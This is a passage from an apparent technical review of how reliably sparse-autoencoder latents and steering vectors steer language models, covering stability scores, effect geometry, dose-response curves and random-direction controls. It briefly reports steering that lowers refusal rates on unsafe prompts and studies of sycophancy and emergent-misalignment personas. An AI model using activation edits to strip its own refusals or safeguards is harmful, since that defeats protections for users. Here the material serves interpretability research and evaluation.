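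They also tried the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the altered ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though on average they worked less well. The vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

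Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for causes of unreliability in 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences behind the average pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may not suit any particular question. Vectors were also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

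A latent's decoder direction might avoid this problem because it is not an average over one set of questions, but its effect on the model's later blocks can still vary with context.

### Scores for agreement between effects

Tan and colleagues could measure a slope because each question had a target answer. Most latents have no such target, so Duan compared the changes to the whole list of logits. Write Δ₁, …, Δₙ for the changes in n contexts and Δ̄ for their mean. Duan defined two scores:

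signed stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose three effects lie along one axis, with values 2, 2 and −1. Their mean is 1, so their cosines with the mean are 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is 0.33, and absolute stability is 1.00 because all three effects lie on the same line. The average cosine between pairs of effects is −0.33, because one pair agrees and two pairs disagree. The signed score is more relevant for steering, since steering with this latent produces the reverse of the usual effect in one context out of three.

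Both scores need a baseline, because each effect is part of the mean that it is compared with. Take n effects of length one, all perpendicular to each other, so that no two have anything in common. Their mean has length 1/√n, and its dot product with each effect is 1/n. The cosine is therefore

(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

With no agreement between contexts, the expected stability is 0.25 for 16 contexts, 0.14 for 48 and 0.06 for 256. A stability of 0.2 may therefore be only slightly better than no agreement.

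The average cosine between pairs does not have this problem, since it is zero for perpendicular effects. If all effects have the same length, it follows from the signed stability S:

average pairwise cosine = (nS² − 1) / (n − 1)

With many contexts, the typical pairwise cosine is close to S², the square of the stability. A stability of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.36, and a stability of 0.2 to about 0.04.

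A high score can also be misleading. Suppose an edit changes three logits by (3, 2, 2) in one context and by (2, 3, 2) in another. The cosine between these changes is 0.94. But raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences from the average matter. Subtracting each context's average change gives (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33), whose cosine is −0.5. Duan's formulas do not subtract the average, so part of a latent's stability could come from a shared shift that has no effect on the text.

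### Duan's test of 1,200 latents

Duan sampled 300 latents from each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were ReLU for GPT-2 and Pythia, JumpReLU for Gemma and TopK for Llama. Duan excluded latents that fire almost never or almost always, but did not select latents by topic or by usefulness in steering.

The contexts were 48-token passages from Wikipedia. For each latent, Duan used 16 passages that activated it strongly, 16 that activated it weakly or not at all, and 16 random ones. This mixture makes the test harder and more realistic, because people often steer with a latent on prompts that don't activate it.

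The edits were small. On new passages, the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the edit, which is zero if nothing changes, averaged about 0.001 in Gemma and 0.007 in Pythia, so most generated words would probably have stayed the same. The stability scores therefore describe the direction in which a latent begins to shift the model's output, rather than a visible change in behaviour. On GPT-2-small, Duan also tried half and twice the usual steering coefficient. The average stability of one group of latents was 0.603, 0.603 and 0.604 at the three strengths, as expected if the first-order approximation holds.

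To measure collateral change, Duan applied a second SAE one to four blocks after the edit and counted how many of a fixed set of its frequently active latents changed in activation by more than 0.05. A stronger edit usually shifts more of these latents, so Duan divided the count by the length of the logit change. In one group of GPT-2-small latents, an edit shifted about 12 later latents and changed the logits by a vector of length 3.5, giving a score of about 3.5.

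This score has two weaknesses. It counts every shift in the later SAE, including shifts that carry the intended effect. If steering with a latent for France activates a later latent for Paris, the score counts this as collateral change. The score also depends on the steering coefficient, because many small shifts can cross the threshold as the edit grows. In GPT-2-small, the score more than doubled when the coefficient rose from 0.5 to 1, even though Duan had divided by the size of the effect.

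### Predicting which latents will behave well

Duan then asked whether properties of a latent can predict these scores before anyone steers with it. The predictors came from four sources:

- **Dictionary geometry:** the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and "crowding", which is how close the decoder direction lies to its nearest neighbours.
- **Activation statistics:** how often and how strongly the latent fires.
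- **Co-activation:** how many other latents fire with it, and how evenly.
- **Direct logit effect:** the decoder direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix, summarised by its size and by how concentrated it is on a few tokens.

Duan fitted a regression on four fifths of the latents, used it to predict the scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured scores. "Full set" means all predictors except activation strength.

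| Model | Signed stability, firing frequency only | Signed stability, full set | Collateral count, firing frequency only | Collateral count, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The full set clearly does better than firing frequency, although correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 still leave most of the variation unexplained. Differences in effect size between latents do not fully explain the predictions. When Duan removed the part of signed stability explained by effect size and natural activation, correlations of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.37 remained for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, while Gemma's fell to 0.24. Gemma's absolute stability was unpredictable even before this adjustment (0.03).

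The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small, latents with crowded decoder directions caused more collateral change (0.47), and in Pythia such latents were less stable (−0.36). In Llama, the size of the direct logit effect best predicted collateral change (0.46). In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector best predicted signed stability (0.35). Someone with a new model would therefore have to fit the regression again, which requires steering with a few hundred latents first.

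Crowding may also have an advantage. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that latents with crowded directions needed smaller coefficients to raise a model's refusal rate on 100 prompts. They suggest that steering with such a latent also affects neighbouring latents. This helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour, but it would also explain the collateral changes Duan reported.

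To test whether the predictions were useful in practice, Duan used them to rank latents held out from the regression. Latents with high absolute stability and low collateral change ranked highest. Among latents with similar predicted effect sizes, Duan took 25 to 32 from the top of the ranking ("clean") and as many from the bottom ("messy"), then steered with them on new passages.

| Model | Blocks after the edit | Absolute stability, clean / messy | Collateral change per unit of effect, clean / messy |
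|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| GPT-2-small | 4 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Collateral scores are comparable only within a model, because logit changes have different scales in different models. Screening improved both scores in GPT-2-small, although the collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama, screening reduced collateral change by a quarter but did not improve stability. In Pythia, it improved stability, but the clean latents also had larger effects, so the comparison is not quite fair. In Gemma, it reduced collateral change by only 4%.

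Stability differs much more between models than between clean and messy latents. It is typically about 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia, 0.6 in GPT-2-small and 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the baseline score for perpendicular effects would be 0.06 if Duan steered each latent on all 256 new passages, or 0.14 if Duan used 48 passages, as in the first stage. These two larger models are therefore only a little above the baseline.

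Model size is one possible reason for this, but the position of the edit may matter as much. Only one block follows the edit in Pythia and four in GPT-2-small, compared with 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. An edit close to the output should have more consistent effects because fewer blocks can change them. Duan's models also differ in training and SAE design, so the data cannot show which of these differences matters most. Testing edits at several depths of one model would help separate the effect of position from the others.

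In Gemma, some effects also reversed direction between contexts, which absolute stability does not measure. A randomly chosen control group scored 0.201 on absolute stability but only 0.071 on signed stability, so about a third of the total alignment with the mean was in the opposite direction. In GPT-2-small the two scores were almost identical, so effects rarely reversed. The choice of score also affects whether screening appears to help in Gemma. The clean latents did worse than the messy ones on absolute stability, but slightly better on signed stability (0.096 against 0.077). Both signed scores are so low that neither group would be much use for steering.

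Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary of 128,000 latents instead of 32,000. The predictors still worked, but the main screening method no longer gave a significant improvement in absolute stability or collateral change. Screening by the direct logit effect alone did improve stability, from 0.210 to 0.258.

These averages cover latents that were not selected for steering. Arad and colleagues distinguish latents that mainly track the input from latents that affect the output, and argue that steering works well with the second kind. A good selection method might find latents whose stability is far above Duan's averages. However, when Duan tried selecting latents, stability hardly rose in Llama, and absolute stability did not rise in Gemma.

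### The shape of a latent's effects

A stability score can be low because the effects point in opposite directions along one line, fall into a few groups, or have nothing in common. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to distinguish these cases. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs at layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, whose nested dictionaries of several sizes are trained together.

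The analysis of one latent has four steps.

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the latent is active. In each one, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and record the logits. This run is the baseline.
2. Set the latent to zero, decode again, and record the logits from this second reconstruction.
3. Subtract the baseline logits from the new ones. Neither run includes the error term.
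4. Divide each change by its length, which leaves only its direction. The directions from all the contexts form a cloud, and a series of tests classifies its shape.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so storing every logit change would be expensive. Hoang and colleagues instead stored the change δ in the vector just before the unembedding matrix U. The dot product of two logit changes is then

(Uδ₁)·(Uδ₂) = δ₁ᵀ(UᵀU)δ₂

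so they could calculate every cosine exactly from the smaller vectors.

They ran the tests in the order shown below and kept the first label that fit. In the table, "variation" means the total squared length of the directions, and a subspace's share is the part of that total within the subspace.

| Label | Shape of the cloud | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | One shared direction | Average pairwise cosine of at least 0.80 |
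| Axis | One line, with effects pointing both ways | One dimension holds at least 80% of the variation, and each side has at least 15% of the contexts |
| Directional mixture | Two to four separate directions | Average pairwise cosine of at least 0.70 within each group, and similar groups when the analysis uses only part of the data |
| Subspace | Effects spread over 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions | These dimensions hold at least 90% of the variation |
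| Residual structure | A shared average, with deviations in 2 to 4 dimensions | At least 10% of the variation remains after subtracting the average, and these dimensions hold at least 80% of that |

The effects of 2, 2 and −1 in the earlier example would become 1, 1 and −1 after step 4. Their average pairwise cosine is −0.33, which is too low for a ray. But all of the variation lies along one dimension, and a third of the contexts have the opposite sign from the rest. FEGA would label this pattern an "axis" if there were at least eight contexts, the minimum it requires.

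To test for a mixture, the researchers fitted models with one to four preferred directions. They used a criterion that penalises extra directions, because adding more always improves the fit. In the subspace test, two dimensions holding 91% and 8% of the variation would together pass the 90% mark, even though the cloud is mostly one-dimensional. FEGA therefore also requires each extra dimension to hold a meaningful share of the variation, and the next one to hold much less.

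A latent that fits no label may still get a weaker description, such as "unresolved", meaning its effects look diffuse or spread over many dimensions. "Undefined" means the tests supported no description at all.

The ray test is strict compared with Duan's results. For effects of equal size, an average pairwise cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a stability of about 0.89. Even the clean group in Pythia would narrowly fail the test on average, and GPT-2-small would fall far short.

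### Value-like and pointer-like latents

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on whether a latent is value-like (tied to stable information) or pointer-like (tied to an operation such as copying).

The value-like latents came from RAVEL, the city test in which an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan. Of the 19,382 latents selected from the three SAEs, 10,632 had enough measurable effects to analyse.

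For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks with 50,000 prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly:

- **Sequence copying:** the model continues a repeated pattern in a string of random words.
- **Word content:** the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words. The model has to find the triggers among distracting words and give the right label.
- **Rule completion:** the prompt states rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model applies one of them to a new name.
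- **Translation:** examples in the prompt establish a pair of languages, and the model translates a new word. This task is a mixture, because the model has to know the word as well as follow the pattern.

A latent qualified if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts and was consistently active across templates and examples. This gave 239 selections but fewer distinct latents, because some qualified for several tasks.

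| Result | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 5 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Axis or mixture | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Other low-dimensional structure | 1,078 | 424 | 530 | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1,860 | 277 | 452 | 74 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 | 159 |
| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents formed a directed ray, or about one in 425. Of the pointer-like selections, 3 of 239 did.

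Value-like latents do have more orderly effects, in that 19% of them had low-dimensional structure, compared with only 1% of pointer-like latents. Rays were more common among pointer-like latents (1.3% against 0.2%), though three cases are too few to conclude much. Hoang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the low-dimensional structure. Removing a latent for France might make other countries more likely on one prompt and other languages more likely on another, so the effects would vary, but within a limited range.

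A single steering coefficient controls only one direction. If a latent's effects span four dimensions, the context determines which combination of them the user gets. Hoang and colleagues conclude that steering an operation such as copying may require an edit that adapts to the prompt.

About 1.2% of the eligible latents from the TopK SAE formed rays, compared with 0.06% of those from the ReLU SAE. But the procedure selected more than six times as many eligible latents from the ReLU SAE, so the two groups are not equivalent, and the comparison is only weak evidence that TopK latents are better for steering.

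These counts come from only one layer of one fairly small model, with at most 64 contexts per latent, and the contexts are highly structured prompts. More than half of the eligible value-like latents are undefined. They failed the ray test, so they belong in the total, but the shape of their effects is unknown. Without them, the share of rays would still be only about 0.5%. The counts also do not show how badly the other latents failed. A latent with an average pairwise cosine of 0.75 misses the ray label, as does one with 0.05, although the first might be quite usable.

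Dividing every effect by its length may also make the clouds look more diffuse than they are, because a context where the latent is barely active then counts as much as one where it is strongly active. FEGA discards an effect only if its length is below 10⁻¹². Hoang and colleagues ran the model in a 16-bit number format for at least one check of the method, and rounding at that precision could scatter the directions of the weakest effects. Repeating the analysis with only the larger effects would show how much the weak ones add to the spread.

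### Can different logit changes express the same behaviour?

Both studies treat a consistent change in the logits as a sign of a consistent effect. One objection is that users care about behaviour, and the same behaviour often requires different words in different contexts.

The multiple-choice questions of Tan and colleagues show that a vector's signed stability can differ greatly from how reliably it produces the intended behaviour. Suppose that the honest answer is A on half of the questions and B on the rest. A steering vector that always makes the model choose the honest answer would raise A relative to B on half of the questions and lower it on the others, so its signed stability, the average cosine between pairs of effects, would be about zero. A vector that raised A relative to B by the same amount on every question would have a signed stability of 1, but it would push the model towards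 the wrong answer half of the time.

The objection is strongest for pointer-like latents. Hoang and colleagues removed groups of them at once, this time keeping the error term, and measured the model's accuracy. For the word-content task, removing nine TopK latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. None of the first nine formed a directed ray. Removing them made the model fail the task on most prompts, but the logit that had to fall was different each time.

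In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected group did more damage than removing matched groups, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE (96% against 98%). Because these tests removed whole groups, they do not show that each latent has a consistent function on its own.

Guo and colleagues measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can be compared across prompts for the same task even when their answers differ. By this kind of measure, an edit that makes the correct answer more likely on every prompt has a consistent effect, even where a comparison of raw logits would not show one.

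However, the objection does not show that steering is reliable in general. Tan and colleagues also scored steering by the target behaviour, whichever answer letter it was assigned, and still found many questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. They studied steering vectors rather than latents, but their results show that effects can be inconsistent in behaviour as well as in wording.

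Logit cosines also give every token the same weight, including the many thousands that the model would never produce in a given context. Two effects could agree on the ten most likely words and still have a low cosine because they differ on the rest. FEGA and Duan's scores are therefore best for a latent that should favour the same words in every context. For a latent that represents a style, a task or a policy such as refusing requests, a low score is a reason to test behaviour directly.

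### Removing a latent and adding it

FEGA removes latents, but steering usually adds them. In a single context, the two edits move the activation in opposite directions, so their first-order effects are also opposite. Reversing all of a latent's effects does not change the cosines between them, so small edits of either kind should show the same amount of agreement across the same contexts.

In practice, FEGA and additive steering usually edit a latent in different contexts. FEGA can test a latent only where it is already active, whereas additive steering also works where the latent would never fire. A latent could therefore have consistent effects on the prompts that normally activate it and inconsistent effects on the prompts where someone wants to use it. The two methods also make edits of different sizes, and when an edit is large, curvature can make their effects point in different directions.

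*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a protocol that tests both adding and removing latents that represent letters, using 416 test prompts. The researchers add a latent's direction, scaled to the latent's typical activation, on prompts that do not involve its letter, and remove the latent on prompts that do. For each edit, they also try random directions of the same length. This control is useful because any sufficiently large change to the model's activations will alter the output somewhat.

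The two tests can also disagree because of a sign error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a case in a small model whose true features were known in advance. One latent pointed in almost the opposite direction to the feature it matched. Forcing the latent on pushed the output into a range that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the latent does nothing.

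Two studies of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B found that few latents change the logits in a consistent direction. Duan added latents from a JumpReLU dictionary on passages from Wikipedia, and Hoang and colleagues removed latents from three other dictionaries on structured prompts. Neither study tested both adding and removing the same latents, so it remains unclear how well a latent's consistency under removal predicts its consistency when someone steers with it.

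## Varying the strength and comparing with other directions

A successful edit with one latent at one strength is weak evidence of what the latent does, because the same latent might do something different at twice the strength, or an arbitrary edit of the same size might have worked just as well. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) check for both in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, using a table they call a steering grid. Its columns are steering coefficients, and its rows are types of edit: one latent, several latents together, or a random direction. Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with it at one typical strength, which fills only one cell of the grid.

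Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which all use a narrow vocabulary to answer open-ended personal questions. For questions like "What's a question that fascinates you?", 82% of Qwen's answers contained at least one of eight nouns, such as "consciousness" and "existence", compared with only 0.3% of its answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. They chose latents that were much more active on the personal answers, scaled the latents' decoder directions to length one, and added multiples of them at every token position. Their main coefficients ran from −1,000 to 1,000 in Qwen but only from −10 to 10 in Llama, because the average activation has a length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama.

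### How the effect changes with strength

A dose-response curve plots a behaviour against the steering coefficient. According to the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the total probability of words for the target concept should follow an S-shaped curve, even though most of the individual words peak and then fade. They also derived the cost of a small edit:

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

ΔCE is the increase in cross-entropy loss. V is the variance of the logit changes per unit of α across the tokens the model would have predicted, averaged over contexts. For a small edit, the increase in loss therefore grows faster than the intended effect. In experiments with steering vectors, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model tested.

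The intended effect often declines at larger strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering vectors for personas at coefficients from 1 to 20. The model expressed the persona most strongly at low to moderate coefficients, while the coherence and relevance of its answers fell as the coefficient increased. Anthropic's study of social bias also found that the model's abilities declined outside a limited range of strengths. The useful range can differ between latents, even for similar topics. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), some latents for coffee had no visible influence until the coefficient reached 10.

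A dose-response curve can also cast doubt on a latent's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one Qwen latent "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most often opened with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. They then steered with it on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each coefficient.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with philosophical nouns | Lexical diversity, relative to no steering |
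|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 56.2% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 34.4% | 61.5% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.16 |

Strengthening the latent made disclaimers rarer, which would not be expected if it simply produced them. At a strength of 500, the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". However, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 without steering, so on Qwen the contemplative voice was mostly damaged text.

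The result on Gemma is cleaner. One latent had a similar label, and subtracting 200 times its direction made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6% without steering. Lexical diversity hardly changed. However, 61% of the steered answers still contained a disclaimer.

A behaviour that rises and then falls as the steering coefficient increases doesn't by itself show that a latent has a second meaning. For a Qwen latent labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical nouns appeared in 51% of answers at a coefficient of 500 but only 1.4% at 1,000. The share fell because 89% of the answers at 1,000 were broken text.

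To find out how common such switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen latents with 12,000 generated answers. Their rule flagged one latent, whose steered answers turned out to be repetitive nonsense. This is weak evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already highly repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The rule also missed the disclaimer latent, because it required a drop in the latent's typical vocabulary and steering had made that vocabulary more common.

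In another test, a language model labelled the disclaimer latent from steered answers, without being told which answers were steered. Two labellers independently described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic", which no labeller had mentioned for unsteered answers. But the steered answers included recipes and car repairs, whereas the unsteered ones all came from personal questions, so the choice of prompts could explain part of the difference.

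### Damaged text that detectors miss

The standard detector in these experiments flagged an answer if it was shorter than 20 characters, repeated a word at least six times in a row, or contained 21 identical characters in a row. Text can repeat the same few phrases and still pass all three tests. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three latents together at a coefficient of 500, the detector flagged none of Qwen's answers to practical requests. But the answers' lexical diversity had fallen to 35% of its normal level, and every answer failed a stricter test for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary.

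They measured diversity with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. If a 100-word answer normally has 60 different words but only 21 when steered, the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.21, which is 0.35 times its normal level. Longer texts repeat more words, so the steered and unsteered answers should be similar in length.

Diversity is not a sufficient test either, because a stream of unrelated words can be highly diverse and make no sense. One edit produced answers 1.17 times as diverse as normal, but the standard detector flagged 54% of them.

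Researchers also check how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. This can favour the wrong answers, because repetition is easier to predict than an unexpected change of style. The disclaimer latent's contemplative answers had 6.8 times the normal average loss per token, above the screen's limit of twice the normal level. The latent that the screen wrongly flagged produced strings of words and commas that passed, with only 1.3 times the normal loss.

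Even a good measure of coherence would not show whether an answer is right. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy in steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Answers with the lowest coherence scores were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the highest. But that correlation means coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variance in accuracy between individual answers.

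These measures also affect which strength researchers choose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers first steered with 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical size of activations. They kept the 40 with the strongest effect and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they then used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This is fairer than using one strength for every latent, but a lenient coherence test would allow edits that are too strong. The first stage could also discard a latent that works well only at a strength other than 0.4.

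### Suppressing several latents at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer latent with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. The three latents' decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Subtracting 500 times the philosophy direction alone left Qwen's answers to practical requests intact. Subtracting 500 times each of the three directions together preserved the headings and layout of its soup recipes but replaced the ingredients and quantities with invented codes.

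The researchers conclude that the model can compensate for losing one latent but not all three. However, the joint edit is also larger. The sum of three directions of length one has length

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

so a joint coefficient of 500 moves the activation by about 956, almost twice as far as the single edit. At −1,000, each latent on its own was enough to break the model's explanation of a car engine. Suppressing any two at −500 also broke it, although most recipes and tyre instructions remained readable. The claim that each latent is harmless to suppress therefore holds only at moderate strength.

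The size of the edit mattered even more clearly when the researchers strengthened the latents. At a coefficient of 500, the joint edit put philosophical nouns into 89% of answers to practical requests, while the philosophy latent alone put them into none. At a coefficient of 1,000, which made the single-latent edit about as large as the joint one, the philosophy latent alone put them into 56%, so most of the apparent advantage of combining latents came from the larger edit.

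The results differ between the other two models. On Gemma, adding three latents at 200 broke 58% of answers to practical requests, while adding one broke none at 200 and only 39% at 400. On Llama, subtracting three latents at 10 broke 21% of answers, and subtracting one at 10 broke none. But subtracting one at 17.9, which matches the size of the three-latent edit, broke 12.5% and reduced diversity just as much as that edit did. With only 24 answers per condition, the difference between 21% and 12.5% could easily be chance.

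Suppression in these tests is also very different from zero-ablation, which only removes the latent's contribution. The philosophy latent's average activation was only about 12 higher on the personal answers than on the practical ones, so subtracting 500 removes far more than that contribution unless the latent's original decoder direction is very long.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied joint edits at natural size. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed different subsets of them, and measured an output such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. Write g(S) for this output when the latents in S remain. The interaction between latents i and j is

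g({i, j}) − g({i}) − g({j}) + g(∅)

where ∅ means that neither remains and all other latents stay fixed. The interaction is zero if their effects simply add up.

Ma and colleagues fitted an additive model to the effects of removing 256 subsets of latents per prompt, then used it to rank other subsets by their effect. Across 18 combinations of model and task, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.978, or 0.996 with terms for pairs of latents. When they combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the correlation was only 0.587, or 0.779 with pair terms. Effects measured one latent at a time may therefore predict the effect of removing several at once well, but that of steering with several at once poorly. The tasks also differed, so these results do not show how much of the gap comes from the size of the edit.

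### Matching the size of a random edit

To compare latents fairly with random directions, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched edits on two numbers. The norm ratio r is the length of the edited activation divided by its original length, and the cosine κ measures how far the activation has turned. Together they determine the relative size of the edit:

‖edit‖² / ‖x‖² = r² + 1 − 2rκ

For an activation of length 1,000, a perpendicular edit of the same length gives r = 1.41 and κ = 0.71. An edit of that length in the activation's own direction gives r = 2 and κ = 1, so an edit's length alone does not determine how it changes the activation's length and direction.

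These numbers need to be measured at each position because activations vary in length. A perpendicular edit of length 1,000 should give a norm ratio of about 1.18 based on Qwen's average activation length, but the measured average was 1.57.

| Edit to Qwen | Norm ratio | Cosine | Answers with placeholder codes | Flagged by standard detector | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy latent, −1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
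| Three latents, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The joint edit produced placeholder codes in 9.7% of answers (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 18.7%), compared with 0.25% (0.11% to 0.54%) for random directions. Checking the cases by hand widened the gap, because three of the six from random directions were ordinary abbreviations or bracketed explanations and two were loops. For the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the joint edit and 2 of 400 for random directions. The difference between the joint edit and the philosophy latent alone is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

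The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three latents, the same number as in the original set. These latents were active on practical text but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. None of the 360 resulting answers contained placeholder codes, which suggests that the codes depend on which latents are suppressed, not just on how many.

But the placeholder test detects the kind of damage that the joint edit caused. The standard detector flagged random edits twice as often as the joint edit, and random directions still reduced Qwen's lexical diversity by about a third. The other models give stronger evidence that direction matters, because on them the standard detector also found much more damage from latents than from random directions. On Gemma, the joint edit broke 58% of practical answers, and random edits of the same length broke 1.7%. On Llama, the figures were 21% and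 0% when the researchers subtracted the directions.

### What a random control can show

Random edits can greatly change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen latent reduced refusal rates almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. A researcher who saw the same drop when steering with a compliance latent might conclude that the latent controlled refusal.

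One remedy is to compare the target's dose-response curve with those of many random directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong), does this with ten random vectors. On Gemma, the curves for the critical-persona vectors had separated from the random ones by the time the coefficient reached 1,000, and the gap was largest at 2,000. A comparison at a much lower coefficient might have missed the effect.

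Edits of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes experiments that compared the model's sensitivity to different directions by plotting the change in the output probabilities against the length of the edit. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes two earlier findings. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance. Lindsey found that removing a latent affected performance much more than doubling its activation. Those two edits have the same length but opposite directions, so testing only one sign can misrepresent a latent's influence.

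Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched edits by their effect on unrelated text. For a small edit with coefficient c along v, the average KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after is about

½c² vᵀFv

The matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the activation. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first needs half the coefficient to cause the same disturbance. Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction's coefficient until the average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

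In a test on Qwen3-14B, a steering vector against sycophancy raised the evaluation score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did. The random directions still raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the vector's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so any first-order effects should cancel in the average. The increase therefore suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction raised this score. Reversing the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90, which shows that most of its effect depended on direction.

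A steering vector that beats random directions may not be the only direction that works, or even the best, because nearly all random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to it. Luo and colleagues also tried 640 directions that were often closer to the steering vector. In the combined data, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, and those at 0.9 had 97%. These directions were constructed in several ways, so alignment may not fully explain the differences in effect.

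The problem may be serious for SAEs, where a latent's nearest neighbour can be closer than this. In the Gemma dictionaries that Khan and colleagues studied, the cosine between a selected latent and its nearest neighbour averaged between about 0.37 and 0.55. A good control should include neighbouring latents as well as random directions. If the neighbours work almost as well, the experiment supports a claim about a region of the dictionary rather than one latent.

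Another control randomises part of the dictionary itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder weights were kept at their random starting values, or close to them in one version. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted factual edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training has found units the model itself uses, although the edit may still be useful.

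### The smallest coefficient that works

Khan and colleagues reduced each latent's dose-response curve to a single number, the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points:

α\* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

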